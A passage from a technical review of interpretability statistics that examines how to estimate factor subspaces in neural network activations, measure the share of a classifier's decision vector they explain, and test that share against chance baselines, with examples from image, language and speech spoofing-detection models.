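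The concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with labels for individual pixels. Zhou and colleagues kept the objects and parts that appeared in at least 10 images, which left 660 concepts. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept at each location in the network's last feature map, a grid of activations that covers the picture. They standardised the classifier's weight vector and scaled it to length 1. The decision vector and the concept vectors are therefore both readout directions, as in the second row of the table above.

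With w for the class's weight vector, q for the concept vectors and r for the residual, the decomposition is:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Least squares gives the coefficients s. To make the result easier to understand, Zhou and colleagues require positive coefficients and favor few concepts. They choose the concepts by greedy search. At each step they try every remaining concept, refit all the coefficients, and keep the concept that leaves the shortest residual.

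Allowing only positive coefficients can make the residual larger. Suppose the weights for "beach" are 2 × sand + 1 × sea − 1 × ceiling, and the three concept vectors are at right angles to one another. The classifier partly relies on the absence of a ceiling, but the method cannot subtract the ceiling vector, so a sixth of the squared length goes into the residual. Projection onto the subspace spanned by the three concept vectors would leave no residual, because a subspace includes negative multiples.

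#### From a class to a single picture

Taking the dot product of each term with a picture's activations a divides the score for that picture among the concepts:

score = s₁(q₁ · a) + s₂(q₂ · a) + … + sₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a + b

The constant b belongs to the final layer. For one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.25% and the residual 40.2%. The explained ratio does not give this breakdown. Zhou and colleagues also draw a heatmap for each concept, showing where in the picture its contribution comes from. Some explanations revealed dubious reasons for correct answers. For example, the network VGG16 recognised a crosswalk partly through the concept "airplane".

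For networks with several layers after the last feature map, Zhou and colleagues replace the weight vector with a gradient averaged over the picture, so each picture has its own decomposition.

#### Human ratings and the residual

Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to compare two explanations of the same prediction, collecting 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, the workers found the new explanations more reasonable than two kinds of heatmap and than Network Dissection, which names the concepts that individual units detect. In a second experiment, workers saw explanations from two networks that had made the same prediction. The new explanations let them tell that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than three shallower networks, and worked about as well as the better heatmap method or slightly better.

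These ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, not whether it is correct. An accurate explanation of the crosswalk prediction should look unreasonable, because one of the network's reasons was poor. The second experiment partly addresses this problem, since the less accurate networks received lower ratings.

The residual is a more direct measure of what the concepts miss. For ResNet50 on scenes, it averaged 65.9%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts in their explanations. They do not say whether the percentage refers to length, squared length or contribution to the score. The concepts explain 34% if it is squared length and 57% if it is length. Either way, projecting the weights onto the subspace of all 660 concepts would leave a residual no larger than the greedy search left. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast list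 of concepts might not eliminate the residual, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept.

### What later decompositions changed

Several later methods work with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so the text "striped markings" can supply a concept vector without labelled pictures. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, decompose each image's representation instead of the class weights. They search CLIP's activations for recurring features, have a language model name and score them, and use a greedy search to select concepts that together reconstruct the images' representations well. They then discard the residual and train a new linear classifier on the reconstructed representations. This classifier averages 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for one trained on the full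 representations.

The concepts fully explain the new classifier only because Gong and colleagues removed everything else from its input. Similar accuracy does not show that the classifier on the full representations relied on the same concepts. In the example with silence and the trace of synthesis, a detector that lost one of these correlated cues could still do fairly well with the other.

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues learn a matrix that converts both the image and the name of each class into concept scores. Multiplying the two scores for each concept and adding up the products gives the score for the class. The concepts' contributions therefore account for that score exactly, but it can differ from CLIP's own. On a set of 100 classes, the method and CLIP agreed on the most likely class for 69% of images when the method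 used 250 concepts, and for 93% when it used 4,751. The concept names can be misleading. For example, the leading concepts for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a checkered or solid red sauce".

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes directions taken from CLIP's weight matrices. It measures how faithful a set of concepts is by the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction from those concepts. This cosine is the square root of the explained ratio if the reconstruction is an orthogonal projection. A language model also rates how coherent the concepts are. One of the methods compared produced highly coherent concepts but poor reconstructions, even when it could use more concepts.

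### Matching the vector to the question

| Question | Decision vector | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How do genuine and spoofed recordings differ inside the model? | Contrast between true labels | Labelled recordings |
| How do the recordings that a detector accepts differ from those it rejects? | Contrast between predicted labels | A trained detector's predictions |
| Which changes in the activations would change the score? | Weight vector, or the gradient if later steps are non-linear | Access to the detector's weights |

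Xiao and colleagues use the contrast between true labels as the decision vector. For frozen speech models, this suits the first question and is the only choice available. For fine-tuned detectors, they want to know what detection relies on, which is closer to the third question. The weight vector or gradient, projected onto the factor's class contrasts, is then a better choice than the label contrast.

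Calculating both versions of the ratio for the same detector would also help to interpret the existing results. If fine-tuning raised both ratios for silence, it would also have changed how the detector calculates its score. If it raised only the contrast-based ratio, the difference between genuine and spoofed recordings would have moved closer to the silence contrast, but the score would not have become correspondingly more sensitive to silence. Both versions would have to use activations from the same layer, because ratios from different layers could differ for other reasons.

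## How should a factor's subspace be estimated?

So far, factor subspaces have come from class contrasts, but other estimation methods can give different ratios for the same decision vector. Networks often store a property redundantly, so several subspaces may each contain enough information to recover it.

Suppose two activations each average 2 units higher in silent frames than in speech. Within each class they are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The class contrast points along (1, 1), but a classifier trained to detect silence gives the less noisy activation more weight, and its best weights are proportional to (4, 1). For the decision vector (1, 0), the explained ratio is 0.50 if the subspace is estimated from the class contrast and 16/17, or 0.94, if it is estimated from the classifier's weights.

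### Five estimators

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways to estimate a subspace from labelled activations:

- *Class means* uses the span of the labels' average activations.
- *Covariance with labels* records how each activation varies with an indicator that is 1 for a given label and 0 otherwise.
- *Logistic regression* trains a classifier to predict the label and uses the span of its weight vectors.
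- *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) looks for directions in which the label averages are far apart relative to the variation within each label.
- *LEACE* finds the projection that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the factor while changing the activations as little as possible.

The first two methods are nearly the same. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the last method, shows that a label's covariance vector is the difference between the label's average and the overall average, multiplied by the label's frequency. These vectors span the same subspace as the class contrasts. The class means also span it if the analyst first subtracts the overall average. Otherwise the subspace can gain an extra dimension unrelated to the factor.

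Logistic regression and LDA give readout directions, which depend on the noise as well as on the averages. These directions also depend on how strongly training penalises large weights. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weights from ridge regression, a linear method with such a penalty, approach the class contrast as the penalty grows. In the silence example, the weights turn from (4, 1) with no penalty to (2, 1) with a penalty of 2, and the ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.80. With a very large penalty, the ratio approaches 0.50.

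Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained logistic regressions on an image network's activations for 148 concepts, using 100 images per concept. Every training set was perfectly separable, so the weights could grow without limit, and their direction depended on the training algorithm.

### Why LEACE does not give a share

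LEACE first whitens the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then projects them orthogonally and reverses the whitening. In the original coordinates, the projection is generally oblique. It projects onto the class-contrast subspace, and the LDA directions determine where in that subspace each vector lands.

In the silence example, LEACE moves vectors onto the line through (1, 1) along the direction (1, −4), which is perpendicular to (4, 1). This splits the decision vector (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.8), with squared length 1.28, and a remainder of (0.2, −0.8), with squared length 0.68. The two parts are not perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to 1.96 instead of 1, and neither can be read as a share of the decision vector's squared length.

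The error can be much larger. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers projections that preserve one direction exactly and remove another whose cosine with the first is ρ. Any such projection lengthens some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). When ρ = 0.9, their squared length grows more than fivefold.

An orthonormal basis for the subspace that LEACE projects onto gives a ratio of 0.50, the same as with class contrasts. Measuring every length after whitening instead gives 0.64 here. This is a true share, but of the whitened length, which gives more weight to directions with little variance.

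### Testing what a subspace contains

Naowarat and colleagues test a subspace by training new linear probes on the part of each activation vector inside it and on the part outside it. They use four measures:

| Measure | What the probe predicts | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The factor, from inside the subspace | Accuracy as high as with all activations |
| Leakage | The factor, from outside the subspace | Accuracy no better than guessing the commonest label |
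| Purity | Another factor, from inside the subspace | Error as high as when guessing the commonest label |
| Interference | Another factor, from outside the subspace | Error as low as with all activations |

The subspace *contains* the factor if retention is high and leakage is low, and it is *disentangled* from the other factor if purity is high and interference is low.

The experiments used separate sets of data for estimating the subspace, training the probes and testing them. The first experiment used representations from BERT, a language model, of short biographies labelled by gender (two classes) and profession (28 classes). The second used representations from the eleventh layer of HuBERT of recordings labelled by phone (39 speech sounds) and speaker. The subspaces in the second experiment were estimated from five hours of speech by 40 people, and the probes were trained and tested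 on speech by 40 other people.

The table gives retention and then leakage, in percent:

| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
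| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| *All activations* | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| *Commonest label* | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression found subspaces that retained information about gender, profession and phones, but much of the same information remained outside them. A new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time after the gender subspace was removed from BERT. Subspaces estimated from class means and covariance left far less information outside, but also retained somewhat less.

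LEACE matches LDA on retention and the covariance method on leakage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained afterwards without a penalty make the same predictions, even if the projections move the data onto different subspaces. When used to keep a factor, LEACE removes the same directions as an orthogonal projection onto the LDA subspace, so retention is the same. When used to erase a factor, it removes the same directions as erasing the covariance subspace, so leakage is the same too. An orthogonal projection can achieve both only if its subspace includes both sets of directions, which can double the number of dimensions.

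For the explained ratio, class contrasts therefore seem the better default. If a detector's weight vector is orthogonal to all of them, its average score is the same for every label. A weight vector orthogonal to the LDA subspace can still give different average scores. In the silence example, the decision vector (1, −4) has a ratio of 0 with the LDA direction, yet its score separates silence from speech with 65% accuracy, assuming normal distributions and equal numbers of silence and speech frames. Its ratio with the class contrast is 0.26.

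Fine-tuning can change which estimator works well. When Naowarat and colleagues used versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the covariance method retained gender with only 72.9% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for logistic regression. Profession had become so widespread in the activations that a random 28-dimensional subspace retained it as well as the full space did. In such a network, finding a factor in a subspace is little evidence that the factor appears only there.

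#### Other factors inside the subspace

The profession subspaces also contained gender. With the covariance method, a probe inside the profession subspace misidentified gender only 0.8% of the time, and removing that subspace raised the gender error of a probe on the rest of the representation from 0.9% to 15.2%. A probe inside the gender subspace predicted professions no better than always guessing the most common one, but that subspace has a single direction, which can hardly distinguish 28 professions. The profession subspaces have 27 or 28 directions, which leaves plenty of room for gender. A test of disentanglement therefore has to check each factor's subspace for the other factor.

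In HuBERT, removing the speaker subspace barely affected phone recognition. But the speaker subspace estimated from class means contained a lot of phonetic information. A probe restricted to this subspace had a phone error rate of 38.7%, compared with 88.3% for the LDA subspace. A ratio for speaker identity based on class means could therefore partly reflect differences between speech sounds.

### When the factor has labels that nobody sampled

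The speaker results were poor for every estimator. The LDA and LEACE subspaces gave under 50% accuracy, compared with almost 80% for the full activations. Naowarat and colleagues suspected that the subspaces had overfitted to the 40 people used to estimate them. When they estimated a LEACE subspace from the same people used for the probes, its scores were close to the best possible, and leakage fell to 2.7%, which is chance level. LEACE guarantees zero leakage only for the data used to fit it.

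They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 other speakers and varied its number of dimensions, out of 768:

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

Estimating the subspace from more speakers improved containment, but good containment also required hundreds of dimensions. A subspace that large also held much of the phonetic information. Choosing another layer did not solve this problem, because no layer had both high retention and low leakage for new speakers.

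Attack type may pose the same difficulty, because people keep building new speech synthesisers. A subspace estimated from the six attack programs in the ASVspoof 2019 training set could miss differences among the 11 new ones in the evaluation set. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the subspaces separately for each test set, but each ratio then describes only the attacks in that set.

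Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, obtained more encouraging results with language models. They estimated subspaces for concepts such as animals while leaving out individual animals or a whole category, such as mammals. When they replaced part of the model's activity with points sampled from the subspace, the generated text often named animals absent from the estimation data. For the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, subspaces estimated from class means, classifier weights and unlabelled variation all scored between 1.54 and 1.59 out of 2.

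This does not show that the subspaces were equally good. The sampled points were centred on the concept's average activation, and random points around that average, with no estimated subspace, scored 1.39. The same baseline did much worse in larger models, so the directions mattered more there. The explained ratio uses only the directions, so a well-placed centre does not improve it.

### Does the direction match its label?

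A probe can predict a label well by detecting something that tends to occur with it. To measure this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first trained a probe to recognise a concept, such as a horse. They then trained a second probe only on pictures without horses, to separate those the first probe had misclassified from others. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at recognising the original concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The mean cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

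Some of this overlap may be legitimate, since a cow shares many features with a horse. But the probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation, and directions computed from class means were very similar to those from the probes. Probes that had to match the object's outline responded less to the background. The equivalent for speech is to label the relevant frames rather than whole recordings, as Xiao and colleagues do for silence.

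The choice of examples without the property also matters. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* points out that comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" isolates whether the opinion is positive or negative, whereas comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" isolates the presence of an opinion. Schnoor and colleagues warn that a concept's direction depends on a rather arbitrary set of comparison examples, and show that someone can manipulate the concept's measured importance by choosing a direction that produces the desired scores.

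The effect can be large. In Xiao and colleagues' results for XLSR on ASVspoof 5, the cosine between the text-to-speech contrast and the direction for genuine speech fell from 0.73 to 0.28 when they compared text-to-speech with voice conversion alone. For a single direction, that lowers the ratio from 0.53 to 0.08. The subspace spanned by all the attack contrasts is less sensitive to the choice of comparison, because before any rescaling it contains the difference between every pair of attack types. It still depends on which attack types the dataset includes.

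### Varying one factor at a time

An analyst who controls the data can change one factor while holding the others fixed. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transformers learn factored representations* with small networks trained on artificial sequences. Five independent hidden processes generated each sequence, and each token combined the outputs of all five.

To find the subspace for one process, they fixed the outputs of the other four and generated many versions of the remaining one. They then subtracted the average activation for that fixed setting to remove the other four processes' contribution. They repeated this for many settings, pooled the results and took the directions with the greatest variance. The theory predicted two dimensions per process, or ten in total. In the trained network, covering 95% of the variance took a total of 14 dimensions across the five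 subspaces and 12 for the combined data, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly.

This method requires factors that can vary independently. A sound engineer can pass the same recording through several codecs, or trim its silence without changing the speech. But nobody can change a speaker's gender while keeping the speaker the same, and changing the synthesiser often changes the rhythm and pauses too. When one process depended on another, Shai and colleagues used regression to predict each process's state from the activations, and took the span of the regression weights as the subspace. This readout subspace may miss part of the factor, as logistic regression did in BERT. Matched recordings also help with correlated labels, which cause further problems when several factors share a direction.

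### Choosing and checking an estimator

For a new analysis, it makes sense to estimate the factor subspace and the decision vector on different sets of recordings, so that they do not share sampling errors. Measuring retention and leakage also requires training and testing the probes on separate recordings. The results are meaningful only when compared with the accuracy using all activations and the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

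The ratio should be calculated twice, once with class contrasts and once with a readout method such as LDA. If the two ratios are similar, the conclusion does not depend on the estimator. If they differ, as they did in the silence example (0.50 and 0.94), a report should give both. For factors with an open-ended set of labels, such as speakers or synthesisers, the split should also hold out some labels entirely. The labels used for estimation need to cover the range the conclusion is about, including recent synthesisers if the detector will be used on their output.

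Xiao and colleagues' coverage vectors do not allow all of these checks, because there is only one vector per label, and probes, LDA and LEACE need many examples of each label. An analyst could calculate coverage separately for batches of recordings, although small batches would make it noisy, or run the checks on average activations instead. Even with the published method, an analyst could estimate an attack subspace from half of the attack programs, calculate the ratio for a decision vector based on the other half, and see how much the ratio changes.

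## How large must a ratio be to exceed chance?

Two directions in the same space nearly always overlap a little, so an explained ratio is almost never zero. To interpret 14.1% for silence or 1.4% for gender, we need to know what ratio an unrelated factor would have. Xiao and colleagues don't calculate this baseline. The closest they come is comparing labels. On the development part of ASVspoof 2019, one vocoder's contrast has a cosine of 0.608 with the direction for genuine speech, while the average for vocoders is 0.067. This comparison identifies an unusual vocoder, but it doesn't show whether the ratio for the whole factor is high.

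### A random direction

The simplest baseline treats every direction in the space as equally likely. Take a fixed subspace of rank r in a space of d dimensions, and draw a random vector by giving each coordinate an independent value from a standard normal distribution. If we rotate the axes so that the first r of them span the subspace, the explained ratio is

E = (x₁² + … + xᵣ²) / (x₁² + … + x_d²).

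Each coordinate's share of the squared length has the same expected value, and the d shares add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The expected ratio is therefore r/d.

E follows a Beta(r/2, (d − r)/2) distribution, as *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves for a random vector and a fixed subspace. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves the same for a fixed vector and a random subspace, so the distribution is the same whether we treat the decision or the factor as random. The variance of E is 2r(d − r) / (d²(d + 2)), which follows from the general formula for the variance of a Beta distribution in *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026).

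Xiao and colleagues do not state how many neurons their vectors cover, but speech models of this size typically have 24 layers with 4,096 such neurons each, or d = 98,304. The expected ratio for a two-label factor is then about 0.001%, and 99% of random directions have a ratio below 0.007%. Almost every published ratio is far above what chance would produce. Even the smallest value for gender, 0.1%, is about 100 times the expected ratio, although Xiao and colleagues describe gender as nearly orthogonal to the decision.

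*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, uses this baseline. It works in 768 dimensions and treats cosines beyond 0.108, or three standard deviations, as significant. That threshold corresponds to an explained ratio of only 1.2%.

### Why that baseline is too easy to beat

Neural networks' representations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest, so two unrelated contrasts are likely to share some of those few directions.

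To estimate the effect, suppose two contrasts x and y are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance S, and the variances along the principal axes of S are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The average of (x · y)² is the sum of the squared variances, tr(S²), because the cross terms average to zero. The average squared length of each vector is the sum of the variances, tr(S). The expected squared cosine is therefore roughly

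tr(S²) / tr(S)².

The inverse of this fraction is the participation ratio, a common measure of how many dimensions a dataset effectively occupies. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank. If n variances are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. Shrinking one of those n variances toward zero lowers the ratio from n toward n − 1.

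With a participation ratio of 50, the expected ratio for an unrelated two-label factor is 2%, about 2,000 times the earlier baseline and higher than all the gender ratios for the frozen models. If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, such a factor exceeds 7.6% once in 20 draws and 12.8% once in 100. The 14.1% ratio for silence would still be unusual, with a probability of about 1 in 150, but a ratio of 5% for a two-label factor would not.

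The figure of 50 is an illustration, since Xiao and colleagues do not report a participation ratio for their vectors. But low values are common. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) finds that the participation ratio stays low even in image models trained with a penalty meant to spread the representations evenly in all directions. Rescaling each neuron to the same variance, as Xiao and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem, because correlated neurons still concentrate the variance in a few directions.

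The formula is also approximate, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The error can be large when one direction dominates. If one direction has half the variance and 50 others share the rest equally, the formula gives 25.5%, but the true average is about 13%. Drawing a few thousand pairs of vectors from S and calculating their squared cosines avoids this error.

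### Random subspaces in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they record from many neurons. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to wait for a signal before reaching for a target. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and asked whether neural activity occupied the same subspace during preparation as during movement.

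For each period, they found the ten directions with the most variance. Their alignment index is the variance of the preparatory activity that the ten movement directions capture, divided by the variance that its own ten directions capture:

A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

The columns of D are the ten movement directions, C is the covariance of the preparatory activity, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest singular values of C. The index A is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if they coincide. If the preparatory activity varied along a single direction, A would equal the explained ratio of that direction for the subspace D.

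The index was close to zero in both monkeys, but a low value could arise by chance in a space with many dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues therefore estimated the covariance of the activity over the whole task and drew 10,000 random samples of subspaces from it. The measured index was lower than this baseline (P < 0.001), so the two subspaces were closer to orthogonal than expected by chance.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons from 21 people who used a joystick to chase prey across a screen (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*). The ten leading directions for the player's own position captured 12.4% of the variance related to the position of the prey being chased. If all directions were equally likely, ten of them would capture 10/726, or 1.4%, so the overlap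 looks nine times larger than chance. But when Chericoni and colleagues drew 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance of the combined activity, the alignment index of 0.15 was significantly below chance (p < 0.001).

This second baseline has its own weakness, because noise alone could make the real subspaces look more orthogonal than chance. Each neuron's map covered only 36 positions on the screen, so if two sets of maps were pure noise, each set would spread over at most 35 of the 726 dimensions, and the two would hardly overlap. Random subspaces drawn from the combined covariance would overlap with both. A check by Chericoni and colleagues suggests that noise matters here. They split the trials in half 500 times and compared how the neurons' maps covaried. Two halves of the data on the player's own position were more alike than the player's data and the prey's in only 48% of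 the splits.

A baseline can also come from real data. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same index to compare groups of force-tracking tasks. The index ranged from 0.14 to 0.81 in one monkey's motor cortex and averaged 0.85 for the motor units that drive the muscles. The motor-unit average is a reference value for different tasks that share most of their dimensions.

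For the speech models, an analyst could draw random contrasts from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real vectors. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses such simulated data as its main baseline. It also recommends comparing the participation ratios of the simulated and real data, and rejects the simulation if they differby more than three standard deviations. The check is worth doing here because a covariance estimated from a few dozen speakers and 98,304 neurons will be rough. Passing it doesn't guarantee a good match, since two covariances can have the same participation ratio but different principal axes.

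### Subtracting a random-label control

The procedure used to estimate real factor directions may introduce biases that simulated directions, which come from a formula, don't have. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* introduces a measure, Concept Energy, that deals with this by running the same estimation procedure on random labels.

The study follows two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through 19 saved stages of training. At each stage, it trains probes for 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech, and takes the span of each probe's weights as the concept subspace. It then collects the gradients of the training loss with respect to a layer's activations. These show which changes in the activations would affect the loss most. The calculation has three steps:

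1. Find the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in the concept subspace. For a single gradient, this is the explained ratio with the gradient as the decision vector.
2. Divide the share by r/d and take the logarithm to base 2. The smaller model has 1,024 activations per layer and the part-of-speech subspace has 15 directions, so r/d is 1.5%. A share of 2.9% would score 1, and a share of 1.5% would score 0.
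3. Repeat the first two steps with a probe trained on random labels, and subtract its score.

Each word has one random label, so every occurrence of "house" gets the same label. The control probe can therefore succeed by memorising words, as the real probe partly can.

The control was necessary. For four of the 12 properties, including named entities and the meanings of nouns, even the random-label subspaces captured more than r/d of the gradients, while for several others they captured less. A comparison with r/d alone would have exaggerated the results for the first group and understated those for the second. The control also made scores less sensitive to the amount of training data. When the researchers trained part-of-speech probes on a quarter of the data or less, the peak score rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value without the control, but stayed between 0.98 and 1.14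 times with the control subtracted.

After subtraction, 59% of the measurements in the larger model were positive during the first 32 training steps, and 90% from step 64 onwards. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But this ordering depends on how one defines the event. If the event is when half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated, it comes first for only 4 properties in each model. The researchers also state that a positive score is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

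The spread of the baseline matters as well as its average. The gradients in the smaller model had a participation ratio of about 85, so the share for a random one-dimensional subspace has a standard deviation of 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 16% of the expected share. The explained ratio varies much more because it uses one decision vector instead of thousands of gradients. If all directions are equally likely, its standard deviation for a two-label factor is 1.4 times its average.

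### A permutation test for the explained ratio

A permutation test applies the idea of random labels directly to the explained ratio:

1. Calculate the ratio with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the factor's labels among the speakers or recordings, keeping the number of each label the same.
3. Recalculate the class contrasts, the z-scores, the subspace and the ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
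5. Count the shuffles whose ratio is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Step 3 has to repeat the whole calculation, because any part of it could bias the ratios upward. Chericoni and colleagues did this for another of their measures, repeating all 50 rounds of training and testing for each of 500 shuffles. For the speech models, the network needs to run only once, because an analyst can store the neuron counts for each speaker and add them up in new combinations.

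#### What to shuffle

The shuffle should move labels between the units they belong to. Gender belongs to speakers, so all of a speaker's recordings should share one label after the shuffle. Splitting 20 speakers into two groups of ten always contrasts ten particular voices with ten others, whether or not the groups differ in gender. If the analyst shuffled individual recordings instead, both groups would contain every voice, the differences between voices would average out, and the baseline would be wrong.

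Attack type is a property of the attack program, so a dataset with few programs cannot give a very small p-value. The development part of ASVspoof 2019 has six programs, two of which use voice conversion. There are only 15 ways to choose two programs from six, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/15, or 6.7%, however high the ratio is. The evaluation part of ASVspoof 5 is more useful because there are 11,440 ways to choose its seven adversarial programs from the 16.

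Silent frames occur in stretches, and neighbouring frames resemble each other. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would break up these stretches. One alternative is to shift each recording's labels by a random amount, wrapping them round from the end to the start. This keeps the length of the silent stretches and changes only their position.

#### A baseline that training can move

Shuffling also reveals that the baseline depends on the decision vector. Suppose each recording has its own vector, such as its average activations, and S is the covariance of these vectors. The contrast between two random groups of recordings then has a covariance proportional to S. For a decision vector d of length 1, the expected ratio is roughly

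dᵀSd / tr(S),

which is the share of the variance between recordings that lies along d. This is because two random groups rarely contain exactly the same proportion of fakes, and any difference in that proportion pushes their contrast towards d.

Fine-tuning pushes genuine and spoofed recordings apart, so it probably raises the share of variance along d. If 20% of the variance lies along d and the rest is spread over many directions, a random split of the recordings has an average ratio of about 16%. Part of what Xiao and colleagues attribute to training could therefore be a change in the baseline. For example, after fine-tuning on ASVspoof 2019, XLSR's ratio for silence on that dataset rose from 14.1% to 30.0%. The ratios for attack type and vocoder tended to fall, but these come from spoofed recordings alone. A good detector should leave little variance along d among those recordings, so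 the baseline for these factors could well have fallen.

The post-training results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Post-training also teaches a model to separate the classes, yet the ratios for gender, HN and frequency stayed close to their original values. Running the shuffles before and after training would show how far the baseline moved.

If a factor is more common in one class, the analyst can also shuffle its labels within each class. This preserves the imbalance, so the test shows whether the overlap is larger than the imbalance alone would produce.

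#### Many tests and untrained networks

Xiao and colleagues' chart for the frozen models contains 82 ratios. With a threshold of 5%, about four of these would pass by chance even if no factor was related to the decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.06% and requires at least 1,639 shuffles per ratio.

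The paper suggests repeating the analysis on a network with random weights as a simple first safeguard. In its example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews to some extent, although the model had learned nothing. For the speech models, this comparison would separate what the network learned from what is already in the sound. Quiet frames differ from loud ones before any network processes them, so an untrained XLSR might also show an overlap between silence and the decision. If its ratio were near 14%, the result for the frozen model would reflect the ASVspoof 2019 data rather than anything XLSR learned from speech. A permutation test cannot detect this, because the overlap would be real in both networks.

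### Intervals and noise

A bootstrap interval shows how precisely the data determine the ratio, which a p-value does not. The analyst draws as many speakers as the dataset contains, at random and allowing repeats, then recalculates the decision vector, the contrasts and the ratio. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Xiao and colleagues give no intervals, so it is unclear whether a difference such as that between 14.1% for XLSR and 13.0% for HuBERT would appear in a different sample of speakers.

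The ratio cannot be negative, so even an unrelated factor will have an interval above zero. The relevant comparison is therefore with the shuffled ratios. If noise in the decision vector is independent of noise in the factor's contrast, the noise turns both vectors away from their true directions and usually lowers the ratio.

Splitting the data in half gives a rough estimate of how much noise lowers the ratio. Suppose the silence contrasts from two halves of the speakers have a cosine of 0.7, and the decision vectors from the two halves have a cosine of 0.8. Noise has then reduced the ratio to about 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its true value, so a measured ratio of 14% would correspond to 25%. This correction is somewhat too large if the measured ratio comes from the full dataset, which is less noisy than either half. It also fails if the silence contrast and the decision vector share noise, which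 can raise the ratio.

### Why dividing by the effective rank is not enough

Xiao and colleagues divide each ratio by the factor's effective rank to compare factors with different numbers of labels. If all directions were equally likely, this would at least give every factor the same expected value, 1/d. It would still not show whether a particular result exceeds chance, because the spread depends on the rank. Suppose again that the variance lies in 50 equal directions, and that the effective rank equals the number of dimensions:

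| Unrelated factor | Average ratio | Ratio exceeded once in 20 draws | The same, per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, 1 dimension | 2% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 16 labels, 15 dimensions | 30% | 46% | 3.0% |

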